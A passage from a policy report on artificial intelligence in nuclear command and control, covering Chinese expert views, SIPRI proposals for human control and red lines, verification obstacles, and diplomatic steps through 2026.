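Experts still propose more than officials do. Jiang wants China and the United States to consider promising not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and to explore a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. Authors in the 2023 survey had made similar proposals. One of them complained that China's ambiguous position on autonomous weapons was reducing its influence. Others were suspicious of arms control. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie thought the United States had joined talks on autonomous weapons partly to gain time to build an unbeatable lead. Su and Yuan conclude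 that the dominant view in China is still that arms control could limit its power.

The dispute over survivability also continues. In *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), Su's co-author Yuan describes Chinese fears that American AI could find land- and sea-based launch facilities and seriously threaten China's second-strike capability. A few pages later, he reports general confidence that strategic stability will last. This only weakly confirms the 2023 findings, because Yuan repeats much of the earlier survey's wording and many of its sources. He also cites an article that Jiang co-wrote for the danger to the nuclear balance, so the two recent studies aren't fully independent of each other either.

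At least one finding from 2023 now looks out of date. Su and Yuan reported a consensus among Chinese experts that nuclear-armed states had given no clear sign of intending to apply AI to their nuclear weapons. Yuan repeats this almost word for word, but he also writes that such states are integrating AI into NC3. Both statements can be true only if "nuclear weapons" means just the missiles and warheads, a much narrower meaning than is usual in this debate.

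The obstacles to Chinese AI have probably shrunk as well. Su and Yuan expected American chip controls to hurt China in the short term, but they thought China would eventually overcome them. Yuan now judges that China is rapidly closing the gap in military AI and getting critical technology from abroad despite the controls. He also mentions robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Better technology would not supply the missing data about nuclear crises, however.

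Jiang adds an argument that barely features in the survey. Some Chinese experts believe that China's no-first-use policy, its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, reduces the underlying cause of the danger from AI. A country that intends only to retaliate can have a simpler command system and doesn't have to decide within minutes. This works as long as its leaders are prepared to absorb an attack before responding. If they plan to launch on warning, they are again short of time and tempted to let software judge whether the warning is real.

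Outsiders still can't tell how far China has gone in using AI in its nuclear forces. Saalman finds that most information about China's nuclear command structure comes from secondary sources. One American study she cites suggests that a launch order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units. That would keep the decision with a few people at the top, but it doesn't show what software prepares the information they see. Saalman also notes that China hasn't made clear what it means by "human control".

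## What do Su and her co-authors want states to do?

Su and her co-authors want nuclear-armed states to settle what human control means and to limit AI in specific parts of their nuclear forces. The 2020 report listed many measures that governments could take alone or together. In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan went on to examine how far existing diplomacy on military AI could help with nuclear weapons, and what it left out.

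### The 2020 recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues (2020) recommend four kinds of measure, beginning with raising awareness. Diplomats can't negotiate usefully if they use the same words for different things or disagree about how serious the danger is. Boulanin and colleagues therefore favour starting with informal "Track 2" meetings, where academics and other experts can discuss a problem without committing their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva have since held four such meetings between Chinese and European experts. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one scenario the experts discussed, in which military decision-support software misidentifies a civilian ship and the countries involved have no standard way to communicate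 about the error.

Transparency and confidence-building would come next. The model in the 2020 report is a published Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which lists precautions against system failure, loss of control and cyberattack. Governments could also each name one contact for military AI, because the expertise is usually scattered across ministries and foreign officials don't know whom to call. A state planning to explore the seabed with underwater drones could announce it in advance, so that nobody mistakes the drones for a threat to submarines. These steps are easy to take, but a government can publish a reassuring policy and ignore it, so they are most useful between states that already have some trust in each other.

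States could also work on shared problems. Nobody had a reliable way to test machine learning for use in nuclear systems, and every nuclear-armed state would benefit from one. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest identification signals for underwater drones, which might have prevented the Murmansk crisis in their workshop scenario. They think such cooperation is less likely, though. AI could also help verify arms control treaties, for example by comparing satellite pictures of missile bases with the number of launchers a state has declared. But the same program could help an attacker find the launchers.

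Last, states could agree on limits. Workshop participants were all uneasy about fully automating nuclear command and control with AI, which they thought was morally wrong and likely to cause accidents. The 2020 authors think states might accept a legal ban on this, since they could still use AI elsewhere. States could also keep autonomous reconnaissance vehicles out of certain areas, or promise not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command systems.

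A ban on full automation would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to read the code. The report's precedent is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. That precedent isn't encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining. But few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to launch, so they would have less reason to cheat on this ban. Most workshop participants thought a new arms control agreement was premature in any case.

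States could follow some of the report's most practical advice without an agreement between them. It recommends that a state keep its early-warning system separate from its launch system, with people as the only link, and check every warning with different sensors and algorithms. The algorithms should be trained on different data. In a hypothetical example, if two programs each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 checks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million checks. If they were trained on the same flawed images, they could be wrong together almost as often as either is alone.

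Su and her co-authors also wanted every nuclear-armed state to adopt a no-first-use policy, and Russia and the United States to take their missiles off high alert. They admitted that neither was likely. Some Russian and American workshop participants didn't agree that universal no-first-use would be good for stability.

### What carries over from other military AI

Despite plenty of diplomacy on military AI by 2025, Su and her colleagues found no governance framework devoted to the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons. They examined China's 2021 position paper, the 2023 US-led declaration, two REAIM documents and a UN resolution, and grouped the measures in them under awareness, responsibility, safety and security.

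Awareness measures include dialogues and red lines. The most common red line is respect for international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. That red line adds little for nuclear weapons, because the International Committee of the Red Cross already finds it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could use them lawfully. Su and her colleagues see more value in red lines on how far states may integrate AI into their nuclear forces.

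Responsibility measures, such as training operators and requiring senior officials to oversee risky systems, transfer more easily than human control because each state can apply them privately. Nuclear-armed states differ in who can authorise a launch and in how much they reveal about it, so the same promise of human control could require different things from different states.

Secrecy makes it hard for states to cooperate on safety, which covers testing and data quality. Civilian nuclear power has international standards and peer review under the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear weapon states, prevents them from sharing weapons knowledge widely. Audits of nuclear training data would therefore have to be done within one country or, at most, between close partners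 such as Britain and the United States. Su and her colleagues see a better model in a partnership of 30 countries and the European Union on verifying disarmament, because its members have had to find ways to build confidence without exchanging secrets.

Security measures are meant to stop enemies from corrupting AI systems and to keep the technology from terrorists and other dangerous users. Most of the documents barely address deliberate attacks on AI, though the REAIM Blueprint is the main exception. Export controls already cover some relevant hardware and software, but they work less well for a technology that people can transfer electronically and has many civilian uses.

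### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Almost all the diplomacy that did mention nuclear weapons focused on keeping a human in the loop. Su and her colleagues support the principle but think it covers too little. An officer with a few minutes to assess a report of incoming missiles may trust the program too much and pass on a false warning, which could lead to a nuclear response.

A very accurate program can make this mistake easier. A program might check for an attack once a day, never miss a real one, and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms will be false. An officer who has heard only that the program is 99.9 per cent accurate may assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. An attack is more likely in a crisis, but nobody can say how much more likely.

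The principle also leaves out conventional weapons that threaten nuclear launchers. But as the authors acknowledge, its narrowness lets governments promise human control without giving up any weapon or changing their strategy. That is probably why several have made the promise.

### The two-tier proposal

Su and her colleagues want to keep that promise and build on it in tiers. In the first tier, all nuclear-armed states would commit to human control over nuclear decisions. In the second, they would identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most, through regular talks or by voluntarily sharing information. They would then agree on technical red lines for particular command or delivery systems. National rules would cover related conventional systems, such as missile defences and underwater or space sensors.

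The second tier is necessary because a rule for one system may make no sense for another. For instance, a state might promise never to treat an AI program's output as sufficient evidence of an attack. That would be useful for early warning but irrelevant to software that steers a missile. This example is invented, because Su and her colleagues leave the drafting of red lines, the hardest part of the proposal, to the states.

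They take the idea from UN talks on autonomous weapons, where many proposals would ban some weapons and regulate the rest. Such talks can be slow. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and agreed only in November 2026 to develop rules by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome, which contains no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

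### The obstacles

Su and her colleagues would define rules by the role a system plays in nuclear operations, because governments don't agree on what AI is and a limit on a model's size or computing power would soon be out of date. A rule about software that recommends nuclear targets, for example, would apply no matter which company wrote it or how it worked. It would also cover civilian models adapted for military use. In 2024 the Chinese military adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis.

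States that expect AI to strengthen their forces are harder to persuade, especially if they feel weak. Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss a joint promise of human control with the other four NPT nuclear weapon states. Su and her colleagues would begin with accidental and inadvertent war, since preventing it requires no fundamental change in anyone's forces. They would first work out scenarios in which AI might cause such a war. This is sensible, but it postpones the problem that worries many Chinese experts most. A country that can track its rival's missiles gains a real advantage and won't give it up merely because it fears accidents.

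India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but are outside the NPT. The five nuclear-armed states in the treaty may fear that any limits they accept under it will put them at a disadvantage against those four. Su and her co-authors suggest informal talks, including through Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a US initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 countries, among them some nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. They expect the initiative to allow franker discussion but not to reach a consensus. They offer no specific way to involve North Korea, the country that caused the most concern at SIPRI's workshops.

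Su and her colleagues also cite the analyst Lindsay Rand, who warned in 2024 of the risks of raising AI in high-level nuclear talks at all. They note that AI is already becoming entangled with older nuclear disputes. Governments that might otherwise agree about AI could then fail to do so because they disagree about Ukraine. In 2020 Su and her co-authors thought the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was the only UN forum likely to produce a result. By 2025 Su, Chernavskikh and Wan thought REAIM might be more productive, with the UN taking up its conclusions later. They also saw value in a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons alone.

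Some non-nuclear states object to the whole approach because they think that efforts to make nuclear weapons safer also make them seem normal and distract from disarmament. Su and colleagues respond that some of the groundwork should happen outside traditional disarmament forums and without the label "nuclear risk reduction". A different label doesn't really answer the objection, but opponents of nuclear weapons have since shown that the objection need not prevent cooperation. At a meeting in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

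Verification may be the worst problem, since AI is hard to detect from outside and no government will give foreigners enough access to find out how much its officers rely on software. Su and colleagues therefore propose starting with confidence-building measures and turning them into formal commitments later. Like-minded states could agree on how to test military AI, and in time exchange some results of "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. States could use hotlines and joint centres to deal with AI incidents. They might also agree not to poison the data that safety-critical systems depend on. Protecting AI systems from terrorists and other non-state groups would be a good place to start, because no government wants these groups interfering with its weapons.

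### What states have done

In a 2022 paper for the NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States made the first joint promise to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond keeping a human in the loop for the launch order, to cover warning and advice as well.

The United States put the same language in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before the November launch because its allies thought the subject needed more discussion. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration without it. The REAIM Blueprint for Action included the language in September 2024. Su and her colleagues once misdate the Blueprint to November. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including Pakistan, which is outside the NPT. China did not, but Xi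 joined Biden in a narrower statement that November. By then, five of the nine nuclear-armed states had affirmed human control in some form. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had joined none of these statements.

This was progress on the first tier, but the United States then became less cooperative. In November 2025 it voted in the First Committee against two resolutions on military AI, one similar to a text it had supported a year earlier. Russia also opposed both. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" for the technology.

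The General Assembly passed them anyway on 1 December. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution on nuclear weapons, member states demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. The text covers much more than the launch decision and includes the kind of transparency that Su and her co-authors had sought since 2020. It also stresses that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament, which addresses the fear of normalising nuclear weapons better than a change of label. But it sets no red lines for particular systems, and General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear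 weapon state abstained or voted against.

REAIM has proved a less promising forum than Su and her colleagues hoped. At its third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by a *Beijing Daily* reporter, who wrote that China found the principle of "responsible use" too vague. He also thought both governments feared that rivals would break rules nobody could verify. His explanation is unofficial, but it matches two of the obstacles in the 2025 paper.

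The NPT review conference of 2026 supports the case for keeping AI out of high-level nuclear talks. According to InDepthNews, Russia alone had opposed language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, and a later draft left it out. The conference then failed to agree on a final document, as had the previous two conferences. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames the conflict over Iran. Even if the language on AI had stayed in the draft, it would not have been adopted, because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

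Smaller steps have gone better. In the summer of 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five NPT nuclear weapon states, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). It planned to launch a forum on military AI there in October, with industry taking part. Funding the centre doesn't commit the five states to any limits, but it gives Russian, Chinese and American officials a place to discuss them.

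China and the United States have also moved towards the hotlines that Su and colleagues proposed. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The wording doesn't single out incidents involving nuclear forces. The two governments also still use different terms for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, where the Chinese text has "AI".

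The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but may require less human control, since an officer can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work.
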